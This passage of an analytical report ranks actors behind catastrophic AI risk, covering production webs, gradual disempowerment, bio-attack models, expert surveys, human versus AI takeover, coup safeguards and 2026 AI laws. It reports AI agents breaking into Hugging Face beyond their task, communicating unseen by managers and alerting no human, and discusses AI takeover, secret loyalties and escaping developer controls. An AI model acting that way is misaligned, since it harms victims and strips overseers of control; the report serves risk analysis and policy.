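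Eventually the automated firms in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing supply one another with everything they need. They no longer depend on human workers or customers, so they have no business reason to protect people. Regulators can't follow how the firms work, and even the boards are unsure whether the firms still serve human interests. By the time everyone agrees that the firms don't, people rely on them for basic needs and cannot easily shut them down. The firms keep using up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen.

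Critch and Russell compare this with the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to shut down or regulate. The comparison supports the point about dependence better than the point about independence, because oil companies still need customers and staff. The story also relies on AI systems with poorly chosen goals. The firms' software learned to imitate business leaders who pursued profit and market share, so its developers bear some responsibility even though no single developer caused the outcome.

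In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence even without a sudden leap in AI or a hostile AI system. People influence the economy, culture and the state by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because these systems need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI replaces people in those roles, governments and firms have less reason to serve them. The losses can reinforce one another, because firms that no longer need workers can use their wealth to shape politics and culture, which makes the firms harder to regulate.

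One objection is that people would notice. They could ask well-aligned AI advisers what was happening and vote to change course while they still had the power. This might well work within one country, but a country that slowed automation could fall behind others, and good advice would not remove that pressure. This reply is weaker if governments can agree on common limits.

Another objection is that people would still own the firms and could live on the profits, but ownership protects people only while the state enforces it, and most people own too few shares to live on. Norway draws vast revenue from oil and still serves its citizens well, which suggests that a state does not neglect people as soon as it needs their labour less. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its people as workers and soldiers.

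In some versions of this process, a few owners and officials would gain, so a critic might also say that it has culprits. The outcome would then be closer to a human takeover. Kulveit and colleagues' more distinctive claim is that even those at the top could eventually lose control, because an owner who overruled the AI systems would lose out to one who did not. The weakest step in the argument is probably the assumption that competition would stay that strong, which nobody has shown.

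### What a list of culprits misses

Lists of culprits work badly for this kind of harm because the actors are replaceable. Suppose 20 companies sell management software and there is a 5% chance that a production web will form. If one company closed, the other 19 would take over its customers and the chance would hardly change. An analyst who estimated how much risk each company adds would get almost zero for each, and the 20 estimates would add up to far less than 5%. The Larkfield example had the opposite problem, because each of the three actors was necessary and so seemed to account for the whole risk.

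The analyst can avoid this by first estimating the risk from the whole group, then asking who could change it. For a production web, those people include regulators, who could require firms to keep records that humans can follow, and shareholders, who could insist on human managers across an industry. They may have done nothing wrong, so they would not appear on a list of suspects.

A list of culprits also focuses attention on what actors did, but what people can no longer undo may matter more. A country could test this by estimating how long its hospitals, food supply and public services would keep running if it had to switch off a major AI system. If that time fell from months to days over a few years, the country would be losing control, even if every company and official had obeyed the law.

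## Ranking the actors

When no single actor is responsible for a harm, an analyst can estimate the risk from the whole group and ask who could change it. Deliberate attacks need a different comparison, because potential attackers range from a few with great power to very many with little. The expected harm from any class of attacker is the number of actors in it, times the share who attempt an attack, times their chance of success, times the harm from each success. Most disagreements about who is the largest threat are about one of those four numbers.

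### A few strong attackers or many weak ones

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model this choice for biological attacks. An attacker has to get through N steps between forming an intention and causing an outbreak, and failure at any step ends the attempt. The chance of passing a step depends on the attacker's power *x*, which can be thought of as money, skill and equipment combined:

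p(*x*) = ½ + ½ tanh(*g*(*x* − *x*₀))

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, so p rises from 0 to 1. An attacker with power *x*₀ has an even chance of passing a step, and *g* determines how sharply the chance rises around that point. If the steps are independent and equally hard, the chance of passing all *N* is p(*x*)ᴺ. An attacker with power *x*₀ would have a 1 in 8 chance of passing three steps and a 1 in 64 chance of passing six.

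Sandberg and Nelson also assume that power follows a power law, so the number of actors with power *x* is proportional to *x*⁻ᵃ for some positive constant *a*. If *a* is 2, actors with ten times as much power are a hundred times rarer. If all actors are equally likely to try, the expected number of successful attacks by actors with power *x* is proportional to *x*⁻ᵃ × p(*x*)ᴺ. The first factor is larger for weak actors because there are so many of them, while the second is larger for strong actors and has a greater effect with every added step.

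The model's main result is that an attack, if one happened, would probably come from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But weak actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps in an attack falls.

A simpler version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there are 100,000 weak actors, each with a 0.1 chance of passing each step, and 10 strong actors, each with a 0.9 chance. If they all try and there are six steps, the expected number of successes is 100,000 × 0.1⁶ = 0.1 for the weak actors and 10 × 0.9⁶ = 5.3 for the strong ones. The table shows the results for different numbers of steps, and then for different shares of actors who try.

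| Steps | Who tries | Expected successes, weak | Expected successes, strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | Everyone | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| 4 | Everyone | 10 | 6.6 |
| 3 | Everyone | 100 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 weak, 1 in 10 strong | 0.1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 weak, 1 in 10 strong | 1 | 0.81 |

If every actor attempts an attack, weak actors rank above strong ones when the attack takes four steps or fewer. If only one in 1,000 weak actors attempts it, but one in ten strong actors does, weak actors rank higher only when it takes two steps or fewer. An analyst who knew exactly how difficult an attack is could therefore still get the ranking wrong by misjudging how many people want to carry it out.

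That share is also the number with the least evidence. If weak actors tried as rarely as Righetti thinks PhD biologists would, 100,000 of them would make one attempt about every 33 years. Strong actors' willingness is no easier to estimate, and one in ten may be far too high for states, which can use armies and sanctions instead.

### One very hard step

In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague argues that one step in a biological attack is so much harder than the rest that weak actors hardly matter. To cause a global catastrophe, he reasons, a pathogen has to spread by itself and be unfamiliar to the people fighting it. But how an unfamiliar organism spreads depends mostly on its surroundings, so its makers cannot calculate this from the design. They would have to test it repeatedly, which is expensive and risks discovery. Montague estimates that this step is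 tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones.

Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who in his summary argued that weak actors as a class "represent the bulk of the danger". The abstract of their paper, *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the likely perpetrator is highly powered and that weak actors become the likely perpetrators only when the steps become few. Sandberg and Nelson also anticipate his objection in the abstract, where they state that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mainly limits an actor. Montague's argument is better read as a claim about which version of their model is true.

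If he is right, the effect is large. For example, if weak actors can pass one step only once in a million attempts, then 100,000 of them, each trying once, would have at most 0.1 successes on average, however easy the other steps became.

Montague gives no measurements for his range, though, and his argument covers only novel organisms and global catastrophes. He accepts that someone could use a known pathogen without such tests, but thinks it would do less harm because doctors would know how to respond. It could still kill a great many people before doctors had enough vaccine. If an analyst sets the threshold at a million deaths rather than the collapse of civilisation, an attacker may not need those tests to reach it.

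Montague thinks governments mostly avoid biological weapons because they have easier ways to make war. He therefore focuses on ideological groups that are large enough to pay for the tests and small enough to escape notice. His examples are Aum Shinrikyo and the Rajneeshpuram commune in Oregon, whose members spread salmonella in restaurants in 1984. Neither group killed anyone with a biological weapon, so they are better evidence of motive than of the ability his model requires.

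### What AI changes in the model

AI could make a step easier or remove it by doing the work itself. In the invented six-step example, suppose that three steps depend on knowledge and that AI raises the weak actors' chance of success at each from 0.1 to 0.9. Their expected number of successes then rises 729-fold. If everyone tries, it rises from 0.1 to 73, compared with 5.3 for the strong actors. With the lower shares of willing actors, it rises from 0.0001 to 0.07, while the strong actors' number is still 0.53.

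The strong actors gain nothing in this example because they could already do the knowledge steps. Righetti finds a similar pattern in more careful estimates, in which AI adds far more capable amateurs than capable specialists. It is unclear how much of this has happened. The largest laboratory trial found no clear gain for novices, but it tested models from mid-2025.

The hardest step in a coup is getting soldiers and officials to cooperate, and AI is more likely to remove this need for a president or general than for an outsider. AI may therefore make strong actors more important in coups but weak actors more important in another kind of catastrophe, which is a good reason to distrust any single ranking.

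The model fits companies less well, because a company can cause a catastrophe without attempting one. A developer needs no rare motive to train powerful AI, since that is its business. The share who "try" is therefore close to one, and the threat depends on how often ordinary work goes badly wrong.

### What 272 experts expect by 2030

Models like these show how a ranking depends on its inputs, which specialists have estimated in surveys. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT repository. The 12% estimate for AI-enabled weapons that Axios reported comes from their survey.

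The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own, over three rounds in late 2025. Experts judged severity only for risks they knew well. For each of these, they assigned probabilities to five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

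The experts considered two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, while under "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table gives the average probability of a catastrophe by late 2030 for the risks most directly related to threat actors.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% confidence interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
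| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | – | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

The intervals overlap so much that the order means little. On average severity, dangerous capabilities, competition and weapons tied at 3.49 out of 5, with power centralization at 3.47. The differences are larger once mitigations are included. The estimate for competition then falls by more than half, while the one for power centralization falls by about two fifths. Perhaps the experts think competition is easier to reduce than concentrated power, but Saeri and colleagues warn that they cannot distinguish this explanation from others.

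The percentages are very high, partly because of how catastrophe is defined. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion, so an expert who expected one very expensive cyberattack could give the same answer as one who expected a pandemic. Forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Specialists may also overrate the danger they have chosen to study. The rows also overlap, so their percentages can't simply be added. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could fall under both of the first two rows.

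The study also ranks risks rather than actors. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers armies, gangs and lone attackers together, and "Competitive dynamics" covers both companies and governments. "Power centralization" includes any concentration of wealth and power that AI causes, so an expert could rate it highly and still think a coup very unlikely.

Of all the experts, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks among the three risks that worried them most, and 23.5% included power centralization. No risk came close to a majority, so the results offer little support for the claim that experts fear one kind of actor most.

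### Who should act and who is the threat

Saeri and colleagues asked which actors are vulnerable to each risk and which are responsible for addressing it, rather than which pose the largest threat. On a scale from 1 to 5, developers of general-purpose AI and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) had median responsibility ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks. Members of the public affected by AI had responsibility ratings of 2 to 3 for most risks, though they and AI users were rated the most vulnerable. Companies that supply computing power and data had comparatively low ratings for both responsibility and vulnerability.

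An actor can be responsible for dealing with a threat without causing it, so the responsibility ratings, which place developers and governments at the top, don't rank actors by the threat they pose. One expert, who considered governance actors extremely responsible, explained that protecting the public is ultimately their job.

However, the study's definition of responsibility has three parts: obligation (how far an actor should take the lead in addressing the risk), capability (the skills and resources it has for doing so), and causal influence (the extent to which it "causes or contributes to the harms"). Because the published rating is a single number, readers can't tell how much of a developer's 5 reflects blame. It may mean that the developer should act, that it can act, that it is part of the cause, or all three.

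The list of actors also limits the comparison. It consists of roles in making, running, governing and using AI, so a terrorist would presumably count as a user. Experts rated users as a group at most moderately responsible, but that rating does not measure how dangerous the worst users are. The ratings are good evidence that experts look to developers and governments for prevention. They are weak evidence about who is most likely to cause a catastrophe, though they count slightly against developers because the definition of responsibility includes causal influence.

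### Rival rankings

Analysts who do rank actors reach very different results, often because they have different harms in mind.

Luke Kemp, a researcher on societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, ranks powerful institutions as the largest threat. In *Agents of Doom*, a 2021 article for BBC Future, he argued that a small number of organisations, such as arms makers, fossil fuel producers and large technology companies, create most of the world's catastrophic risk. They have the resources to build dangerous things and profit from doing so, while other people suffer most of the harm. This ranking has the best historical support. Governments and their contractors built the nuclear arsenals, and no terrorist group has come close to doing the damage those weapons can do.

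The record would look much the same if large institutions simply did most things, good and bad. It also comes from a time when dangerous technology was expensive. Kemp's view is strongest for AI while only a few companies can train frontier models, and it weakens as downloadable models gain the same capabilities.

People who expect technology to become cheap tend to rank many weak attackers as the largest threat. *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, warned that wider access to biotechnology enlarges the pool of possible attackers. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes most of the catastrophic risk from biology to terrorism. It argues that past bioterrorism was "extremely rare and fortunately wimpy" mainly because the technology was limited, and concludes that AI could change this dramatically because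 many people would be willing to carry out attacks.

The whole ranking depends on that explanation. If attackers have been rare because the work was too hard, AI could enable many more of them, but it may not add many if the reason is that few people wanted to start an epidemic. The small number of known attempts fits both explanations.

Sceptics also question how much harm a successful attacker would do. *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk*, from a series of essays disputing high risk estimates, notes that the fossil record contains only one confirmed case of a disease wiping out a mammal species (a rat on Christmas Island). It adds that simple public health measures in Wuhan and the surrounding province may have reduced COVID-19 cases by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020. Natural diseases are an imperfect guide to engineered ones, and both points are much better arguments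 against extinction than against millions of deaths, since COVID-19 killed millions anyway.

Martin's report for the Center on Long-Term Risk ranks war between states as the greatest threat from human misuse of AI. States have the most destructive weapons, and in a war their leaders accept dangers they would refuse in peacetime. The report doesn't rank threats from AI systems themselves, so its ranking is compatible with the view that those are greater. Respondents to a 2019 survey, *Cyber-Biosecurity Risk Perceptions in the Biotech Sector*, also ranked states and their proxies as the greatest risk. They were considering intrusions into biotechnology companies' computers, and might well have answered differently about the release of a pathogen.

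Ord ranks AI systems first. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in ten from AI that does not share human values, compared with one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in 1,000 from nuclear war. One reason to rank AI so high is that societies recover from most wars and plagues but might never regain control from a system more capable than any human opponent.

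Ord's numbers are personal judgements, and other people's are lower. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasters in a large tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%. Their own experts placed misalignment slightly below weapons and cyberattacks, but were estimating smaller harms over five years. The two results are compatible, because a person could expect attackers to cause the next disaster that kills a million people and AI systems to cause the first one from which humanity never recovers.

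The experts answered in late 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A panel surveyed today might rank misalignment higher, although the breach did little lasting damage.

### A human takeover or an AI takeover

Analysts who care most about permanent outcomes also have to decide whether human or AI takeover would be worse, because a dictator with AI, like an AI itself, might be impossible to remove. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's study of coups with two others, compared the two in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025). His title goes against the usual assumption that even a bad human ruler would be better than a machine.

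Part of the argument is that someone who seizes a country or the world by force is unlikely to be a typical person, and may well be unusually ruthless, vain or cruel. Developers try to train their AI systems to be honest and considerate, and people can inspect and correct that training in a way they never could with a tyrant's upbringing. A system that took control might keep some of what its developers taught it, and it would have no old enemies to punish.

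But selection applies to AI systems too. If a system seized power against human wishes, its training would have failed in at least one important respect, so the good behaviour of ordinary models is a poor guide to how it would behave. OpenAI's agents give some idea of the problem, since many of them attacked Hugging Face after noting that this was outside their task.

An AI system's goals could also be stranger than any person's. A dictator usually has a family, likes some of the same things as other people, and wants someone to rule. A system whose only goal was to maximise some measurement might have no reason to keep people alive, so extinction seems more likely under such a system than under a human ruler. However, a sadistic ruler could cause suffering on purpose, while an AI system indifferent to people would have no reason to.

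Ranking the actors depends on how likely each outcome is as well as how bad it would be. Suppose, for example, that a human takeover would destroy 60% of what is valuable in humanity's future and an AI takeover 90%. The human takeover would then be the larger expected loss if it were more than 1.5 times as likely as an AI takeover. An analyst who is confident that developers will solve alignment could easily believe that it is, because a perfectly obedient AI system cannot take over by itself but would be very useful to a person trying to seize power.

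The argument about character seems too uncertain to settle the ranking either way. Nobody has observed an AI system capable of taking over, and the dictators we have evidence about still needed human helpers. The argument does show, however, that having a human rather than an AI in charge would not be much comfort.

### How rankings go wrong

The most common mistake in ranking actors is to treat capability as intent. A state with advanced laboratories could make a biological weapon more easily than any terrorist, but this alone doesn't make it the likelier attacker. After COVID-19, analysts at the Combating Terrorism Center argued that the pandemic might encourage groups with apocalyptic goals to seek biological weapons, but discourage groups with narrower goals by showing them that a contagious disease could harm their own supporters. Groups with different beliefs could therefore draw different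 conclusions from the same evidence of what a pathogen can do.

A subtler version of the mistake is to treat an attacker's choices as random. Risk analysts often use event trees, which give each branch a fixed probability. This works for equipment failures, but *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the National Academies' review of a US government assessment, concludes that event trees alone are not enough to model terrorism.

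Event trees can underestimate attackers who look for weak points. Suppose an attacker can choose among three routes with success rates of 5%, 10% and 60%. An analyst who thinks each route is equally likely will estimate a 25% chance of success, but an attacker who has studied the defences will take the third route and succeed 60% of the time. If the defender then cuts that rate to 5%, the attacker will switch to the route with a 10% rate. The underestimate is largest for actors who have the resources to study their targets, so event trees tend to rank states and organised groups too low compared with impulsive individuals.

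Vivid cases also distort rankings. Aum Shinrikyo appears in almost every discussion of terrorism and AI, partly because there are so few other groups like it. One memorable case can show that a type of actor exists, but not how common it is. The Delphi results may contain a milder example. Experts placed overreliance on AI eighth among their top concerns but only 20th by severity, and Saeri and colleagues suggest that salience may explain some of the difference. Slow harms, such as a gradual loss of human influence, have the opposite problem because no single event makes them memorable.

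Some rankings also help the people who make them. A company that wants to keep its models closed has a reason to emphasise terrorists, and one that gives its models away, monopolies. Defence ministries name foreign rivals. Dario Amodei ranks authoritarian governments ahead of AI companies, which supports his company's case for staying in the race. But he also names his own industry as the next greatest danger, which he would not do if his ranking were purely self-serving.

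Analysts with a stake in the answer may still be right, but their stake is a reason to ask the same questions about their own company or country as about its rivals.

### The actors side by side

A table is less tidy than a ranked list, but it keeps the outcomes separate. The evidence column covers the harm listed in the same row, which can be very different from the actor's better-documented activities. Criminals, for example, have a long record of using AI for fraud and extortion, but almost no record of causing catastrophes. The rows overlap, so an analyst cannot add their risks together.

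| Actor | Main outcome | Means | Motive or incentive | Checks | Evidence for that outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developers | AI takeover through carelessness; supplying other actors | The best models and vast computing power | Revenue; fear of falling behind | Law, customers, lawsuits after visible failures | Moderate on weakened pledges and missed warnings; indirect on catastrophe |
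| Heads of state and commanders | Human takeover | Lawful authority over soldiers and officials | Keeping or extending power | Courts, legislatures and subordinates, some of whom AI could replace | Strong on power grabs without AI; none with automated forces |
| Company executives and insiders | Human takeover, perhaps through secret loyalties | Control over training, or access to unrestricted models | Power, money or distrust of others | Boards, colleagues, audits, the state | Weak; no precedent, and experiments only on small models |
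| States and armed forces | War; lasting repression | Arsenals, spies, legal powers | Security and advantage | Deterrence, domestic law, rival ministries | Strong on repression within a country; mostly games and simulations on AI-caused war |
| Criminals | Damage far beyond what they intended | AI that they buy, steal or download | Money | Police; the need for victims who can pay | Weak; the known cases are much smaller |
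| Terrorists and lone attackers | Mass-casualty attack | The same AI, with few helpers | Ideology or grievance; few want mass death | Skill, materials, police, unwilling recruits | Limited; a few failed attempts and one large laboratory trial of older models |
| AI systems | AI takeover | Speed, hacking skill, many copies | Goals picked up in training | Monitoring, limited access, shutdown | Strong on small breaches; indirect on takeover |
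| No single culprit | Gradual loss of human influence | AI adoption across the economy and the state | Ordinary competition | Common rules; the ability to manage without the systems | Mostly argument, with small cases such as the flash crash |

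## Choosing measures for each kind of actor

A government that ranks terrorists as the largest threat gains little by passing another law against them, because mass murder is already illegal and nobody knows who the next attackers are. Its new rules will mostly apply to others, such as developers whose models could help an attacker or firms that could sell the attacker DNA. A government that worries more about developers can regulate them directly. One that worries about its own head of state needs rules that the head of state can't suspend.

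To turn a judgement about which actors are most dangerous into a rule, lawmakers have to find someone who could prevent the harm and whom a court or regulator can reach. The start of the duty also matters, because a duty that begins when a company sells a model doesn't cover what the company does with the model before then.

### Audits, incident reports and liability for companies

Developers are dangerous mainly because competition rewards haste, so the usual measures make haste more expensive or harder to hide.

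*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that Illinois will require large developers to hire an outsider each year to check their compliance with the state's new act. An audit is only as demanding as the standard the auditor applies, so if a developer writes its own safety policy, the auditor may simply confirm that it kept a weak promise. Several companies have already weakened their safety policies.

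Incident reporting requirements address failures to disclose known incidents. A legal deadline would have shortened OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach, but not the time OpenAI took to notice the breach.

Liability lets victims recover their losses, so a regulator doesn't have to know in advance which precautions are worth taking. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two US bills that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. Liability works better for breaches of the size seen in 2026 than for catastrophes. A company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to take care.

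A fine or lawsuit against the company may also leave the responsible manager unpunished. One planned bill would reach insiders by imposing criminal penalties on employees who deploy unauthorised AI systems or disable safeguards. But prosecutors might find it easier to convict the engineer who disabled a safeguard than the executive who wanted it disabled.

### Keeping capabilities from attackers and thieves

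Developers can refuse dangerous requests, check who their customers are and reserve some models for approved users. Identity checks work best against people who give false names. The scientists whom Anthropic blocked in September might well have passed such checks, since they would have had genuine credentials. None of these measures affects someone who runs an open-weight model on a rented server, unless the cloud company also checks its customers.

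Screening DNA orders works whichever AI model the attacker used, so it remains useful after open-weight models catch up. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and ask customers with suspicious orders what they want the DNA for. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues left out the problem of getting materials, which screening makes harder. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, and could also split an order between several companies or buy a machine that makes DNA. A screening law therefore has to cover every supplier, including the makers of those machines.

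To guard against thieves, a law could use RAND's security levels to forbid a company from training a model with certain capabilities until the company can resist a given class of attacker. California requires less. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a developer's published framework must explain how the developer secures unreleased model weights. A company could meet that requirement while admitting that it couldn't stop a foreign intelligence service.

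### The Forethought safeguards against leaders

Forethought recommends rules on what AI systems may help with, technical measures to enforce those rules, and a spread of power so that no one person can drop them. The rules would go into model specs (documents that describe how a developer wants its models to behave, and which it uses in training) and into contracts with governments. They include the following:

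- AI systems obey the law and refuse to help anyone get round a developer's security or plant a secret loyalty.
- No individual commands enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders pass through several officials or need approval from several senior ones, possibly with a judge able to veto them.
- Armies develop their AI with systems from several independent projects.
- Government AI does not serve a party or help officials entrench themselves.
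- AI-assisted weapons research has oversight from more than one part of government.

Forethought is unsure which rules would work best. Planting a secret loyalty might not be illegal, so a system trained only to obey the law could agree to do it. Overcautious rules would slow ordinary work, which would give a leader a respectable reason to remove them.

Enforcement is difficult because much of the preparation for a coup looks innocent. Lobbying is legal, and defenders look for software flaws the same way attackers do. Forethought therefore wants developers to keep logs and review each user's activity over many sessions, alongside information about the user's job. To find secret loyalties in a model, auditors would need access to its internals and training data, and ideally to the training code and its full change history.

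Developers could also make a loyalty harder to plant. Different human teams would control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work, and several people would review every piece of code. The developer would take a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store copies of the fingerprint in several safe places, so that any later tampering could be detected. But a fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty planted during training. There is also no robust defence against retraining, which researchers do every day and which can remove a model's safeguards.

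Another proposal is to have AI systems alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. None of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack told a human, which suggests that developers would have to deliberately train systems to give such alerts.

Using several AI suppliers protects an army from a disloyal executive at any one of them, but gives less protection against a president who buys from all of them. Contracts have a similar limit, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. A supplier's conditions restrain a government only if the other suppliers insist on them too, or if the legislature makes them law.

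### How many hands should hold a dangerous capability

These safeguards conflict with the measures against attackers and thieves, which work best with few holders and a lot of secrecy. Forethought proposes sharing dangerous capabilities with several trusted parties, such as auditors, government safety institutes and more than one branch of government. If nobody were given access, one person who got round the guardrails would have the capability alone.

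A simple model with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose *n* organisations hold a capability, and each has a yearly chance *t* of losing it to a thief. The chance that a holder uses it to seize power is *s*/*n*, because other holders can resist. While the risks are small, the total is roughly *tn* + *s*/*n*, which is lowest when *n* = √(*s*/*t*). With *t* at 0.5% and *s* at 8%, the results are:

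| Holders | Theft | Seizure of power | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5% | 8% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| 4 | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| 16 | 8% | 0.5% | 8.5% |

In this model, if theft became four times as likely, the best number of holders would fall only from four to two, so people can disagree considerably about the threats and still agree that one holder and sixteen are both bad choices. However, the model treats the two harms as equally serious and assumes that the holders are independent. Four companies that obey the same president count as one holder if the president is the threat.

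The right number of parties with access also depends on the capability. Forethought would share strategic advice widely, since it is useful to most people and dangerous mainly when only one side has it. It would give hacking tools first to people who secure critical systems, with several parties watching how they used them. It would keep military capabilities inside government, under more than one overseer. It would give both employees and auditors access to the best AI research systems, so that nobody could use them to give an AI a secret loyalty too sophisticated for anyone else to detect.

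### One national project or several

The same conflict arises in the debate over whether a government should merge its country's leading AI developers into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several separate ones on racing, security and the concentration of power.

A merger would end the race between Western companies. It would help less if regulation could slow the race instead, and rivals sometimes compete to look safer or expose one another's faults. The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooled computing power might give the United States a longer lead and so more time to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might centralise its own efforts in response, and it would be politically hard to pause a project founded to beat China.

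A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government help with security. But it would also be a more valuable target, so it would attract more serious attacks, and perhaps earlier ones. Forethought concludes that a merger is more likely to keep out weaker thieves than to keep out China, which would have the means and a stronger motive. A government might get much of the security benefit by requiring high security at several companies and helping them achieve it.

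Supporters of a merger also argue that a single bureaucratic project might develop AI much more slowly, which anyone who fears AI takeover would welcome. They add that each additional project is another chance to build a system that escapes control. If each project had an independent 10% chance of building one, the chance that at least one of five projects would do so is 41%. Real projects copy one another's methods, so their failures are unlikely to be independent, but several projects probably carry more of this risk than one equally careful project.

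The main argument against a merger is that it would concentrate power. A sole project would have no competitor able to inspect its models for secret loyalties, and no commercial reason to sell its best systems. Because the project would also work closely with the government, the merger would remove one of the few centres of power outside the state. For this reason, Forethought tentatively thinks a merger would probably do more harm than good, though it calls the overall question very unclear.

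Some designs try to serve both aims by having a government centralise only the training of the largest models, while many companies adapt them and sell access. Legislative committees, courts and, ideally, allied countries would oversee the project, and no official could direct it alone. Forethought admits that these arrangements would be a weaker check than competition, because a government can reverse a policy more easily than a company can ignore a rival.

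Whether an analyst accepts a single well-guarded AI project depends largely on how they rank the actors. They could reasonably accept one if they think AI takeover is far more likely than a coup, but they have less reason to if they think the two are about equally likely, because regulation can provide much of the same gain in safety and independent rivals are hard to replace.

### Which actors the laws of 2026 bind

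Laws in force or passed by late 2026 deal mainly with developers.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Main duties | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Assess and reduce serious risks; report incidents | Military and national security uses; some purely internal use |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for large ones | Publish a safety framework; report incidents and internal risks | Users; lawful federal activity |
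| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar, from January 2027 | Outside audits |
| Illinois act | Much as in California | Disclosure statements to the state and whistleblower protections from January 2027; safety framework and outside audits from January 2028 | Users |
| White House accord | Six companies that chose to sign | Internal controls, an outside evaluator, a board committee | Every other developer; legal penalties |

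The European Union's law has the strongest sanctions. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations does. But the law exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it offers little protection against military or political leaders.

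The three American states set a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed it now, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. On paper, the laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, including Chinese developers, but it would be hard to collect a fine from a company with no American office.

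The fines are also small. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine is at most 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the heavier duties. The laws are more likely to work through publicity and whistleblowers than through fear of fines.

#### Internal use

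A law that applies only to released models would have missed most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

California's law covers part of this gap. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk to include risks from a developer's own "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. But the public learns less than the state does. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) explains that a developer has to publish a report on a model before making it available to third parties. Assessments of internal use go to a state agency, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Those assessments can include only what the company knows, and OpenAI's managers didn't know in early July how much their agents were communicating.

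The definitions leave other gaps. California counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a separate clause covers some models that deceive their developer to escape the developer's controls. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so a similar breach in California might not have to be reported. The act also measures catastrophe by deaths, serious injuries and damage above $1 billion, so a bloodless seizure of power might not qualify. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

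#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed a voluntary accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". NDTV Profit lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers. First, each company monitors its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

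The accord covers conduct during training, so it fits the breaches of 2026 better than a rule about released models. The board committee could restrain even a chief executive, provided the chief executive doesn't choose its members. But the accord has no common auditor or standard test, so a company could hire a lenient evaluator. It is also a weak response to a race, because it restrains only companies that were already willing to accept restraint and doesn't cover developers that didn't sign, among them the Chinese companies behind some of the strongest open-weight models.

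It does even less about the government. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer also helps lead the force and that it answers to the president and his chief of staff. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the federal government.

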